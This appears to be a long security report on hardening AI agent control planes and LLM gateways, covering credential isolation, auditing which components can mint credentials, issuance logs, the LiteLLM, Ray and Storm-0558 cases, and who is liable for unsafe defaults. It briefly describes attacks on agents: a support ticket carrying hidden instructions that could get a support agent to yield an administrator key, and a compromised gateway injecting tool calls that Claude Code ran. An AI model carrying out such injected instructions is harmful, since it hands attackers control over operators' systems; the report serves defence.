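Several measures reduce the damage when someone takes over a broker. Each covers something different, so a control plane that holds credentials for many people probably needs all of them.

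If the control plane encrypts each tenant's credentials with a different key, one stolen key exposes only that tenant's credentials. A *tenant* is a customer or department that shares the control plane with others. A key service outside the control plane holds the keys. Separate keys do little against an intruder in the running control plane if the key service gives the control plane any key it requests.

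The key service can require a valid login from the tenant before it decrypts anything. If a control plane has 50 tenants and four of them use it while an intruder is there, the intruder gets four tenants' credentials instead of all 50. But agents then can't work overnight unless their tenants approve that in advance, and the intruder can misuse those approvals.

*Narrow host permissions* would have made both the LiteLLM route and the AgentCore flaws much less useful to an attacker. A gateway that only calls outside model providers needs no cloud permissions, and an attacker gains nothing by reading the credentials of a role that has none. BeyondTrust recommends not attaching a role to a sandbox whose code doesn't need AWS.

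The default matters because few people write cloud permissions by hand. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created roles with permissions across the whole account. A toolkit should instead create a separate role for each agent, limited to that agent's memory and secrets. AWS seems to be moving in this direction. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December.

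*Restricted outbound traffic* means the gateway can connect only to the tools and model providers on a list. This blocks the metadata service, other private addresses, and any server an attacker might send a stolen key to. The network or the operating system has to enforce the restriction, because an intruder with administrator rights can change the gateway's own settings.

Some gateways need the metadata service, for example to call models on the same cloud platform with their own role. In these gateways, the part that forwards requests to addresses chosen by an administrator should run as a separate process that can't reach the metadata service. Even a strict list of permitted destinations doesn't stop an attacker from sending data out through a permitted tool, such as the mail system.

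*Storage that never returns a secret in clear* can use a credential but has no function for displaying it. To change a key, an administrator enters a new one. By contrast, The Hacker News reports that anyone could read every stored provider key on a LiteLLM server that used the example master key. The control plane should also require administrators to re-enter a credential when they change the address that receives it. Otherwise, an intruder could point a tool at their own server and receive the credential in the next request.

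This measure protects private keys best, because a key service can sign a request without releasing the key. It can't fully protect a password or an API key, because the outside service has to receive it. The program that sends the request must hold the credential in memory, where an intruder who can run code in that program can read it. Wiz found a flaw (CVE-2026-59821) that let a LiteLLM administrator run code with full rights inside the gateway's container.

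The part that decrypts credentials should therefore be a small, separate process with no plugin system or administrator's dashboard. It takes the name of a credential and a request, checks that the request is going to that credential's registered address, sends it with the credential, and returns only the response. An intruder in the rest of the control plane could still misuse the tools through this process, but only until the operator shut them out. The Drift attackers, by contrast, had stolen the tokens themselves and could use them from their own machines until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them.

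## Which components can mint credentials, and how can that be audited?

If an intruder mints a new administrator key in a control plane, that key keeps working even after the operator shuts the intruder out and replaces every stolen credential. Nobody has a reason to notice it. Operators therefore need to know beforehand which people, programs and secrets can mint credentials, and to have a record of every credential minted.

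### Direct and indirect minting

In a small product, the gateway itself usually issues tokens. *Direct minting* means creating a credential by the intended means, either when a program that holds the signing key signs a token or when an administrator calls the issuer's key-creation route. *Indirect minting* means changing something else that gives the same power.

| Indirect means | Why it amounts to minting |
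|---|---|
| Changing a role | A user who becomes an administrator can create keys as one |
| Rewriting configuration | The configuration may contain the administrator's login, or the list of signing keys that verifiers accept |
| Writing to the token table | If the control plane checks tokens by looking them up, a new row is a new token |
| Running code inside the issuer | The code can use whatever the issuer uses to create tokens |

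Indirect ways to mint credentials are easy to overlook, because the people who have them don't think of themselves as issuing credentials. LiteLLM looks up its virtual keys in a database, so any person or process that can write to that database can add a key. This may include a backup job that restores tables. Signed tokens prevent this, because write access to the database isn't enough to produce a valid signature. But if the same database stores users' roles, someone who can write to it can make themselves an administrator and then request a signed token.

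### Searching backwards from the issuer

An auditor can find which components can mint credentials by drawing a graph. Every component, role and secret is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can obtain B's authority, for example by reading B's password, changing B's code or logging in as B. Anything with a path to the credential issuer can mint them, however long the path is.

To find the whole set, the auditor starts at the issuer and follows the edges backwards:

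```
function who_can_mint(issuer, edges):
    found = {issuer}
    queue = [issuer]
    while queue is not empty:
        target = take_first(queue)
        for each edge from source to target:
            if source is not in found:
                add source to found and to queue
                next_step[source] = target
    return found, next_step
```

The search visits each edge once, so it is fast even for thousands of nodes. The auditor can use the `next_step` record to print the chain from any node to the issuer. If a system has several issuers or signing keys, the auditor must run a separate search for each.

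The gateway below is modeled on an old version of LiteLLM. Its owner has added a monitoring server and an AI agent that handles support tickets.

```
support agent ──► monitoring server ──► read-only account

│

▼
master key ──► administrator role ◄───► configuration
                     │                        │
                     ▼                        │
                  ISSUER ◄────────────────────┘
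                     ▲
                     │
             database password
```

| From | To | Reason for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator role | Issuer | May create a key for anyone |
| Database password | Issuer | Gives write access to the token table |
| Configuration | Issuer | Can make the gateway load new code |
| Configuration | Administrator role | Contains the dashboard login |
| Administrator role | Configuration | May change any setting |
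| Master key | Administrator role | Authorizes every management call |
| Read-only account | Configuration | The route that changes settings does not check the caller's role |
| Monitoring server | Read-only account | Stores that account's key |
| Support agent | Monitoring server | May run commands there to investigate faults |

The search first finds the administrator role, the database password and the configuration, then the master key and the read-only account, then the monitoring server, and finally the support agent. All seven of the other nodes can therefore mint credentials. A customer who hides instructions in a support ticket might get an administrator key, although nobody meant to give the support agent any power over credentials.

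The auditor can now delete one edge at a time and repeat the search:

| Edge removed | Nodes that can still mint, besides the issuer |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Read-only account to configuration | 4 |
| Support agent to monitoring server | 6 |
| Master key to administrator role | 6 |
| Configuration to administrator role | 7 |

Adding the missing role check stops the read-only account, the monitoring server and the support agent from minting credentials. Moving the dashboard login out of the configuration does not, on its own, stop any component from minting them, because the configuration can still load code into the gateway.

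The result is only as accurate as the list of edges. An auditor working from LiteLLM's documentation would have missed the edge from the read-only account to the configuration, because that account was supposed only to read. It is safer to repeat the earlier test of every route while logged in with each role, and draw an edge wherever a management call succeeds.

The graph can also be missing nodes. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* recommends looking for disagreements among several sources, such as source code, deployments and issued credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no source code deserves attention first. The control plane's own background jobs belong on the graph too. According to the paper, these jobs run with special privileges in most products, but the paper's own system puts them through the same checks as customers'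 agents.

An edge means that A is enough by itself. When an attacker needs two things, such as a stolen copy of the database and the salt key that decrypts it, the auditor can add a node for the pair and draw edges to it only from components that can get both.

### What a search for minting misses

An attacker can do harm with credentials that already exist. Obot, a platform for managing MCP servers, failed to enforce its access rules on the route that connects users to those servers. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-101084* (2026) explains that any logged-in user who knew a restricted server's ID could call its tools, and Obot would supply the stored OAuth credentials. The user minted no credentials, so a search starting from the issuer wouldn't have found the problem. Auditors should run the same search starting from each stored tool credential.

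An attacker who controls the gateway can also make a connected agent run tool calls without needing any credential. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to its model through a compromised LiteLLM gateway. The researchers replaced the model's response with their own tool call, and the agent ran it on the developer's machine.

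### Nobody may mint more than they hold

Some minting has to be allowed. A developer may need a key for a script, and an agent may need narrower tokens for its helpers. The rule for them is that nobody may mint a credential with more scope than they hold. If *H* is the set of actions open to the caller and *N* is the set that the new credential would permit, the issuer must check that

*N* ⊆ *H*,

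meaning that everything in *N* is also in *H*. Kubernetes applies a version of this rule to roles. By default, users can create a role only if they already have every permission in it.

The rule that a service may grant only permissions it holds is awkward for a service that sets up new agents. Such a service may have to give an agent access to the mail system even though it has no reason to read mail itself, and giving it mail rights just to satisfy the rule would make it more dangerous. A better solution is to keep a separate list of permissions that the service may grant. The audit should count those as the service's own, because an intruder who took over the service could grant them to an agent they control.

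### How LiteLLM broke both rules

Each LiteLLM virtual key can carry a list of the routes it may call. The list was meant to restrict the key, and one check used it that way. But another check, which compared the requested route with the user's role, allowed a route the role didn't permit if it was on the list. A key that listed an administrator's route could therefore pass this check even if its user wasn't an administrator.

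When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked that the key would belong to that user but did not check the list of routes the key could access, so ordinary users could issue themselves keys for all routes (CVE-2026-47101).

The route for updating user accounts had a similar gap (CVE-2026-47102). It limited people to editing their own record but let them change any field in it, including their role. The administrator of a single organization could reach this route directly and take over the whole gateway. An ordinary user could reach it with a self-issued key that covered all routes.

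CVE-2026-35029 is the missing role check in the worked example. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), no setting could work around it. Zenity Labs reproduced the attack on a test server, where a read-only account replaced the dashboard login, became a full administrator and locked out the real administrator. It also found that version 1.81.0 already refused the request, but OSV lists that version as vulnerable, so operators can't assume that a version before the official fix is safe.

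| Flaw | What the caller could change | Kind of minting | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47101 | The routes on their own key | Direct, with too much scope | 1.83.14-stable |
| CVE-2026-47102 | Their own role | Indirect | 1.83.10-stable |
| CVE-2026-35029 | The gateway's configuration | Indirect | 1.83.0 |

An operator who upgraded to 1.83.0 because of the configuration flaw was still exposed to the other two flaws. Obsidian Security reported its findings on February 19, 2026, and the last fixes came out on April 25.

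CVE-2026-47101 took three separate code changes to close, because LiteLLM stored the unchecked list in every function that created, edited or regenerated a key. The first change blocked everyone except administrators from setting the list. That is safe, but it also stops a user from making a narrower key for a script. Checking *N* ⊆ *H* would have kept this use, and the check is hard to forget if only one function can write to the token table:

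```
function save_key(caller, new_key):
    require new_key.owner is one that caller may act for
    require new_key.permissions ⊆ caller.permissions
    issuance_log.append(caller, new_key)      # refuse if this fails
    token_table.write(new_key)
```

Role changes need the same comparison. The update route should also have a list of fields users may change about themselves, such as their display name. Users then can't change a field that a developer adds later until someone puts it on the list.

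Obsidian Security attributes all of this to the single assumption that an earlier part of the program had already done the checking. The function that changed roles relied on the route check, which relied on a list that nobody had verified.

Administrators of the repaired versions can still run programs on the gateway's machine, because LiteLLM lets them register local MCP servers. Obsidian Security confirmed this in version 1.88.0 and considers it a trade-off rather than a bug. Every administrator can therefore read everything the gateway process can read, including the master key, the salt key and the database password, and can mint any credential in the system. Removing someone from the role doesn't take back what they have copied.

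### Cloud permissions that create tokens

A control plane usually runs on Kubernetes or a cloud platform, and the platform's permissions belong on the graph too. Some of them effectively let their holder mint credentials, even though their names don't indicate it.

| Permission | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes: create `serviceaccounts/token` | Create a token for a service account |
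| Kubernetes: create pods | Start a program as any service account in the same namespace and use its token |
| Kubernetes: `impersonate` | Act as another user without needing that user's token |
| AWS: `iam:CreateAccessKey` | Create a lasting key for any user whom the permission covers |
| AWS: `iam:PassRole`, with permission to start a program | Start a program that receives the credentials of a more powerful role |
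| Google Cloud: `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` | Create a short-lived token for a service account |
| Microsoft Entra ID: add a credential to an application | Log in as that application |

An audit should look first for permission to create *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. Deployment systems need this permission, and so does a control plane that starts a new container for each agent. Kubernetes would stop such a control plane from giving itself a powerful role, but not from starting a pod under an account that already has one. Agents should therefore run in a separate *namespace*, or section of the cluster, that contains no powerful accounts.

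### Storm-0558 and a key that opened too much

An audit of issuers also has to cover the services that verify tokens, because a signing key can mint credentials for every service that accepts it. In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel set up to study major incidents, links the group to China.

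Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but did not do so on time. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. Nothing alerted anyone that an old key was still valid.

The key should have worked only for consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft listed the signing keys of its consumer and enterprise systems at one address, but it did not properly update the software that verified tokens. As a result, enterprise mail accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Board concludes that without this error, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department or any other enterprise customer.

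Microsoft's records listed the key as a consumer key, so an auditor who used them to map which services accept the key would have missed enterprise mail. The map has to be based on what verifiers actually accept. For each verifier, the auditor can sign test tokens with keys from every other environment and confirm that the verifier rejects them all.

### Entra actor tokens

Two years later, a security researcher found a similar error in Microsoft Entra ID, the login service for Microsoft's cloud. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes *actor tokens*, which Microsoft's services used to act for users when they called one another. Exchange, the mail service, could get an actor token and wrap it in a second, unsigned token that named any user in the organization. For 24 hours, whoever held the actor token could in effect mint tokens for any of those users to access the service it covered.

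An older interface to the directory, Azure AD Graph, also failed to check which organization the actor token came from. The researcher could take an actor token from a test organization and act as an administrator of a different one. The researcher otherwise needed only the target organization's public ID and a user number, which an attacker could guess because Microsoft had assigned the numbers in sequence. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.

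Entra did not log the actor tokens it issued, and nobody could revoke them. Reading data through the old interface left no log either. Changes usually left an entry that combined the impersonated administrator's username with the display name "Office 365 Exchange Online", which defenders could search for afterwards. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers could not confirm this themselves, at least for attackers who only read data.

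The attack probably would not have worked from the public cloud against Microsoft's separate national clouds, because they have their own signing keys. The researcher could not test this because they had no access to a national cloud.

The researcher obtained actor tokens by adding a login credential to Exchange's account in the test organization. On the graph, a path runs from permission to add that credential, through Exchange, to every user in the organization. Microsoft has since stopped issuing actor tokens for Azure AD Graph to anyone who logs in with a credential added this way.

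### Keeping the signing key where nobody can copy it

The Storm-0558 key had left Microsoft's control, so the attackers could mint tokens on their own machines. Microsoft examined 46 theories of how they got it and had confirmed none by the time the Board finished its review. Microsoft's leading theory was that an operational error moved the key out of the secure signing system. In September 2023, it said the key was probably in a *crash dump*, a copy of a failed program's memory, but it later acknowledged it had never found a dump containing the key.

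A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a device that stores a key and signs with it but does not release it. Cloud key services do much the same. If the program that issues tokens never has the key in its memory, the key can't end up in that program's crash dump, backup or logs.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in December 2025 for federal agencies and their cloud providers. It requires hardware protection for signing keys in any system whose failure would do at least moderate harm, and a hardware security module (HSM) where the harm would be high. Systems whose failure would do little harm may isolate the key in software.

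An HSM still leaves one edge on the graph of what can mint credentials. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* points out that anyone who gets the HSM's login, or can run code on the machine that uses it, can have the HSM sign whatever they like. An HSM is still an improvement, because an intruder can mint credentials only while they have access.

If the signing service builds each token itself instead of signing any data it receives, it can refuse a lifetime over an hour or an unknown audience, and apply the scope rule to each request. An intruder in the gateway could still obtain some tokens, but not a ten-year administrator token.

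Signing tokens in a separate service also takes longer. Ping Identity's *HSM support* notes that buying more hardware raises the number of signatures per second but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. If that wait is too long, a control plane could use a signing key that lasts one day. The HSM certifies a new key each morning, and the gateway keeps it in memory. Someone who steals the daily key can mint credentials until the day ends. Verifiers have to check both the token and the key's certificate.

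### Separate keys and short lives

Galluzzo and Regenscheid also say that a key should cover the smallest reasonable group, such as one tenant, and must not work outside it. A leaked key then exposes only that group, unless verifiers accept any key on a shared list, as Microsoft's did.

Keys should also be separated by purpose. If the key that signs tokens also signs the log of issued tokens, an attacker who steals it can forge both a token and the log entry that makes the token look legitimate.

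| Where the signing key is used | Longest recommended use in the NIST draft |
|---|---|
| Cloud service, one key for several tenants | 30 days |
| Cloud service, a separate key for each tenant | 3 months |
| An organization's own system | 1 year |

Storm-0558 used a key that was about seven years old. Automatic replacement would have made it useless long before, but issuers don't always offer it. When Łaskawiec compared the NIST IR 8587 draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, Keycloak had planned but not yet built automatic replacement of signing keys (Łaskawiec, 2026, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*).

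### A log that the issuer can't rewrite

An *issuance log* has one entry for every credential the issuer creates. Each entry must record the token's unique identifier, a hash of the whole token, the token's user, agent, audience, scope and expiry, which key signed it, and which person or program requested it. The log should never contain the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then steal the token.

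The issuer should be able to add entries to the audit log but not change or delete them, so the log belongs in a separate account with different administrators. It should write each entry before it releases the token. If the issuer can't reach the log, it should refuse to issue tokens, because a real token without an entry looks the same as a forged one.

Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Five Primitives* describes a system that does this and signs each entry, but acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. Someone who kept an earlier copy could detect the change but couldn't prevent it. The copy should therefore go to someone the operator doesn't control, such as the customer of a hosted control plane.

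Role changes and new signing keys need audit log entries too. Otherwise, an intruder could make themselves an administrator without leaving a record, and every credential they minted afterwards would look legitimate.

### Comparing tokens in use with tokens issued

Once the log exists, the operator can look for tokens that verifiers have accepted but the issuer never created:

```
for each token that a verifier accepted:
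    entry = issuance_log.find(token.identifier)
    if there is no entry:
        alert("never issued")
    else if hash(token) differs from entry.hash:
        alert("forged with a real identifier")

for each entry in the issuance log:
    if entry.scope is not within what its requester could grant then:
        alert("minted with too much scope")
```

Microsoft could make a simple version of this comparison even without a log. After it stopped using the stolen key, it knew that every new token signed with that key was a forgery, and it used this to work out whose mail the attackers had tried to read.

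The comparison has gaps:

| What the attacker does | Does comparing identifiers catch it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Forges a token with an invented identifier | Yes | |
| Forges a token with an identifier copied from a real one | No | Comparing a hash of the whole token |
| Steals a genuine token and uses it | No | Proof of possession, or unusual activity |
| Gets the issuer to mint a token | No | Checking the log against the scope rule |
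| Sends a forged token to a verifier that doesn't report what it accepts | No | A list of all verifiers, with an alert when one stops reporting |
| Uses a kind of token that nobody logs, such as an Entra actor token | No | An inventory of every kind of token in use |

The scope check would have caught a LiteLLM user who issued themselves a key for all routes. The check has to read each requester's permissions from a record outside the issuer, because an intruder may have changed the issuer's copy.

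An hourly comparison may also not detect a forged token until up to an hour after it is used. Verifiers can instead look up each token before accepting it, which blocks forgeries rather than only reporting them. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that Google redesigned its login system to rely on such lookups as much as possible, but that this doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. Because each lookup takes time, a control plane might reserve lookups for dangerous actions, such as payments and administrative changes, and check the rest afterwards.

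Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe another design, in which the client receives only a temporary reference and the service fetches the token from the issuer. A forged token then has no reference that the issuer recognizes. Some cloud providers also put private marker data in their tokens and raise an alert if it's missing. The Board considers this useful only as an extra warning, since an attacker may notice the marker and copy it.

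### Logs that are on from the start

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion. The team had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a detailed log that Microsoft sold at the time only with a more expensive license, which the Commerce Department didn't have. Microsoft turned the log on after the attack but couldn't supply entries for the weeks before because it had never collected them.

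The Board recommends that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also wants providers to record every access to a signing key and keep those records while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. An issuance log helps most when operators never thought to ask for one, so a control plane should create it on installation.

Operators also need to test that the comparison works. *Five Primitives* describes a system in which a component meant to verify the log checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A scheduled test can sign a harmless token with a unique identifier, leave it out of the log, present it to a test service, and page someone if no alert arrives within a few minutes.

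## Is an unsafe default the maker's fault or the operator's?

With most unsafe defaults, either the operator or the maker could have prevented the harm. The Commerce Department could have bought the log that revealed the Storm-0558 intrusion, or Microsoft could have given it to every customer. Similarly, an operator could have set a master key for a gateway, or the gateway's maker could have prevented it from running without one. Who is responsible affects whether anyone publishes a warning or a fix and, in the European Union from December 2027, who may have to pay a fine.

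### LiteLLM's policy on setup mistakes

LiteLLM puts the responsibility on operators. The policy in LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* covers attacks on how LiteLLM builds and distributes its software, strangers who get protected data from a gateway, and logged-in users who exceed their permissions. It offered $500 to $1,500 for a report of a stranger getting in. But it excludes attacks that need a setup mistake as "explicitly not in scope", and gives an unset master key as an example. The Hacker News found the same exclusion in LiteLLM's published policy in September 2026.

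The exclusion makes some sense. Someone who reports a gateway with no key has found a problem on one operator's server, and LiteLLM can't log in there and fix it. LiteLLM had also warned operators in its setup guide, which as of September 9 showed "sk-1234" above a comment to replace it with a long random value before any real use.

Makers also want newcomers to get started quickly on their own machines, and they don't control the network. The fullest version of the network argument is in the *Security* documentation for Ray, Anyscale's open-source framework for spreading computing work over many machines. Ray isn't an agent control plane, but its management interface has similar power because it runs whatever code a caller submits. The documentation warns that anyone who can reach certain ports can run code on the cluster, and it makes whoever provides the machines responsible for isolating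 them.

Another argument is that if every optional password were rated a critical flaw, people running the software safely on a laptop would get the same warning as people who had exposed it to the internet, and both groups might start ignoring warnings.

### Why the maker is usually better placed

Under CISA's secure-by-default guidance, makers should protect even customers who have done nothing to secure the product. The advisory on PraisonAI's published signing key applied the same standard, rating the flaw critical (9.8 out of 10) for an installation whose operator had set neither variable. The advisory's text, as GitLab reproduces it, also criticizes the documentation for not warning prominently enough that operators had to set both. LiteLLM's policy, by contrast, treats an operator's failure to set a secret as only a setup mistake.

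Documentation protects only the people who read and remember it. In Wiz's February scan, 103 gateways used the example key despite any warning beside it. The maker can also fix the problem with much less work. If each of the 3,074 operators in that scan needed ten minutes to read the warning and create a key, they would spend about 512 hours, and some would still forget. A developer could probably add automatic key generation to the program in a week.

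Ease of setup is a weak reason to leave authentication off by default, because a program can generate the secret automatically. Ray now does this when a script starts a new cluster on a developer's machine. A maker can't control an operator's network, but it does choose which addresses the program listens on by default and whether the program checks callers.

Makers also cite their safe defaults, as Dholakia and Jaffer did for LiteLLM's JWT flaw. If makers get credit for those, they should also be faulted for unsafe defaults.

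### Wiz and LiteLLM on CVE-2026-59821

Wiz and LiteLLM agreed on what this flaw did but not on how serious it was. LiteLLM administrators can write custom *guardrails*, which are Python filters that check prompts and responses. The function for testing a guardrail ran its code in a sandbox and checked it for dangerous operations. The functions that saved a guardrail for real use did not apply the same protections, so its code could run freely in the gateway's container.

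According to The Hacker News, Wiz described this as root-level code execution, meaning the code runs with full rights in the container. In its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), LiteLLM acknowledges that an attacker could run arbitrary code and read the gateway's secrets, but rates the flaw 2.1 out of 10.

Both agreed that the attacker normally needs an administrator's account first. CVSS, the standard scoring system, counts only what an attacker gains beyond the access they started with. If an administrator already controls everything the gateway can reach, an attacker with that account gains little more by running code.

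Whether that is true depends on the company. In a two-person startup, the gateway's administrator probably also runs the server. In a bank, a manager might have the administrator role to set model budgets, but have no right to log in to the server or read its database password. At the bank, the flaw would let that manager steal every secret on the gateway.

LiteLLM has applied the same assumption elsewhere. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* lists a flaw that let administrators and other users with permission to test model connections read files from the gateway's disk. LiteLLM called it a "defense-in-depth issue" because the caller needed privileged access.

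But LiteLLM's developers had put a sandbox around the test function, which suggests they did not trust administrators to run any code they liked. Trusting administrators also requires that only trusted people become administrators, and flaws in LiteLLM's keys and roles let ordinary users promote themselves. Obsidian Security rated the chain of flaws, which ended with running code on the server, 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

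According to the advisory, LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator on a gateway with no master key, so a stranger could use the guardrail flaw. A score of 2.1 makes sense only if the rating excludes those gateways, as LiteLLM's policy on setup mistakes also implies. Wiz's scan found 191 gateways with no master key. The advisory should have given two ratings, a low one for gateways with a key and trusted administrators, and a critical one for gateways with no key. Version 1.82.0-stable fixed the guardrail flaw.

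### Ray's missing authentication

Ray's maker, Anyscale, went further than LiteLLM in holding operators responsible, and attackers exploited the default for years. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes how a remote attacker could run code through Ray's job submission interface. The entry is labeled "Disputed", and Anyscale argued that the report was irrelevant because the documentation said Ray was not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and also marks it as disputed.

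In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two waves of attacks that their security company, Oligo, investigated. Oligo traced the first to late 2023 and made it public in March 2024. Attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets. Oligo found the second in early November 2025, though it may have begun in September 2024. This time the attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others.

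Oligo saw only a few thousand exposed Ray servers during its first investigation, compared with more than 230,000 in November 2025. The later count includes honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, so the number at risk is unknown. Even so, many operators clearly were not running Ray the way its documentation required. Anyscale regarded the behavior as part of the design, so there was no fixed version for operators to install.

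Anyscale changed its position later that November, when Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication a missing layer in Ray's security and promised to turn it on by default in a future release. Version 2.52.0 supported token authentication but left it off by default. In *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, VulnCheck rated that default 9.3 on the same scale LiteLLM had used for the guardrail flaw.

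| Part of the score | LiteLLM's guardrail flaw | Ray's default |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs first | High | None |
| Special conditions for the attack | Yes | No |
| Harm to the system | Low | High |
| Score | 2.1 | 9.3 |

A LiteLLM gateway with no master key had much more in common with the right-hand column than with the left.

VulnCheck's rating had its own catalogue number for six days. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew the number on December 2, 2025, after MITRE asked it to. The reasons were that it overlapped with the 2023 entry and that the default was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". By the second reason, a maker could keep an unsafe default out of the catalogue by documenting it as intended.

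Following Ray's network advice did not always protect people either. A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a malicious web page use DNS rebinding to run commands on a developer's machine, even if the developer had never exposed Ray to the internet. Ray tried to block browsers by checking each request's User-Agent header, but a page's scripts can change that header in Firefox and Safari. Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026) says that version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and that token authentication would have stopped such an attack even without the fix. This was an ordinary bug, but the open default made it much more harmful.

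Ray's documentation shows how the default has changed since then:

| Version | What happens if nobody has created a token |
|---|---|
| 2.52, November 2025 | Ray starts without authentication |
| 2.59, October 2026 | A script that starts a local cluster generates a token. A main node that someone starts by hand only logs a warning |
| 2.61 | The main node refuses to start until someone creates a token |

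The warning in 2.59 may not achieve much, judging by Superset's experience. The design for 2.61 is stronger. To run without authentication, an operator has to set the mode to "disabled" on every machine and client. A cluster in that mode also rejects clients that send a token, so someone who wrongly believes authentication is on gets an error.

The first default protection came almost three years after the original catalogue entry. Some delay was reasonable, because every machine in a cluster needs the same token and a sudden change would have broken working systems. That doesn't explain the long delay for new clusters on a single machine. Many users will get the protection even later. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, the eight most downloaded versions over the last quarter were all older than 2.59 and made up just over half of all downloads. However, much of that quarter may have been before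 2.59 came out, and the count includes automated builds.

Other companies can supply a safe default before the maker does. Red Hat, which packages Ray in its OpenShift AI product, added network restrictions that protect Ray clusters by default. Red Hat's customers depend on its choices as well as Anyscale's.

### Dividing the responsibility

The maker should be responsible for what the program does when an operator sets nothing or follows the documented instructions. The operator should be responsible for deliberate changes, such as turning authentication off, and for installing fixes and protecting the network. Under this rule, an unset LiteLLM key was mostly the maker's fault, while an operator who puts Ray 2.61 on the internet with authentication set to "disabled" is solely at fault.

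Fault is harder to assign when an operator copies an example key. The operator ignored a plain instruction, but the maker chose to print a working key and could have made the program reject it. Both are at fault, though only the maker can fix the problem for everyone who makes the same mistake. An operator who loses customers' data is still responsible to them, because they trusted the operator and may never have heard of the gateway.

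### What EU law requires of makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers software as well as devices sold in the EU, puts much of this responsibility on makers. Its technical annex, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Essential cybersecurity requirements*, requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", where applicable and based on a risk assessment. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product made specially for that customer.

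Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, according to the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since September 11, 2026. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A gateway that starts with no key and accepts every caller would probably break the rule on defaults. An example key that appears only in the documentation is a less clear case, because it may not count as part of the product's configuration. The act also defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A manufacturer therefore can't safely rely on its own policy on setup mistakes to decide what it has to report.

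The act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts, and so can selling support for more than it costs or using the software to sell other services. A volunteer who publishes a control plane and earns nothing from it has no duties under the act, and neither does someone who contributes code to another person's project. A site such as GitHub doesn't become a seller just by hosting the code.

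The act has lighter rules for *open-source software stewards*, such as foundations that provide long-term support for free software that businesses use. Stewards can't put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on that software, and they don't face the act's fines.

The company that makes LiteLLM also sells a hosted service, and Anyscale sells a platform built on Ray. Either company could argue that its free edition is a separate product that it doesn't sell, but regulators might reply that the free edition brings in paying customers. The act's wording allows both views.

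A company that builds a volunteer's control plane into its own paid product takes on the duties itself. It must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product and investigate the components it uses, for example by checking whether they get regular security updates. If the default is unsafe, the company must fix it, even though the volunteer has no obligation to.

Many control planes are hosted services that customers never install. The act covers a hosted service only when it is part of a product that needs it to work. Medium-sized and larger cloud providers instead fall under NIS2, a separate EU directive that requires them to manage security risks. NIS2 also applies to many organizations in important sectors, such as energy and health, when they run their own control planes.

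### Why the UK password ban misses most control planes

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has banned universal default passwords since April 29, 2024. Under its 2023 regulations, each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. A maker can't base the device's password on a simple counter or on public information.

The ban was meant to end shared defaults like "sk-1234", but the law covers consumer devices that connect to a network or the internet, not a gateway that a company downloads and installs on a server. The regulations also exclude cryptographic keys and API keys from their definition of a password. PraisonAI's signing key is a cryptographic key, and LiteLLM's master key is arguably an API key, so the ban might not apply to either, even on a device that the law covers. It would apply to the login password of a home assistant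 sold with a control plane already installed.

### Official guidance in the United States

CISA's secure-by-default guidance for makers and its May 2026 guidance on agentic AI are both voluntary. Its binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, which are the operators. When CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of exploited flaws on August 17, 2026, those agencies had until August 20 to deal with it. Anyscale had no corresponding duty to turn authentication on, and Saglam wrote that week that authentication was still optional.

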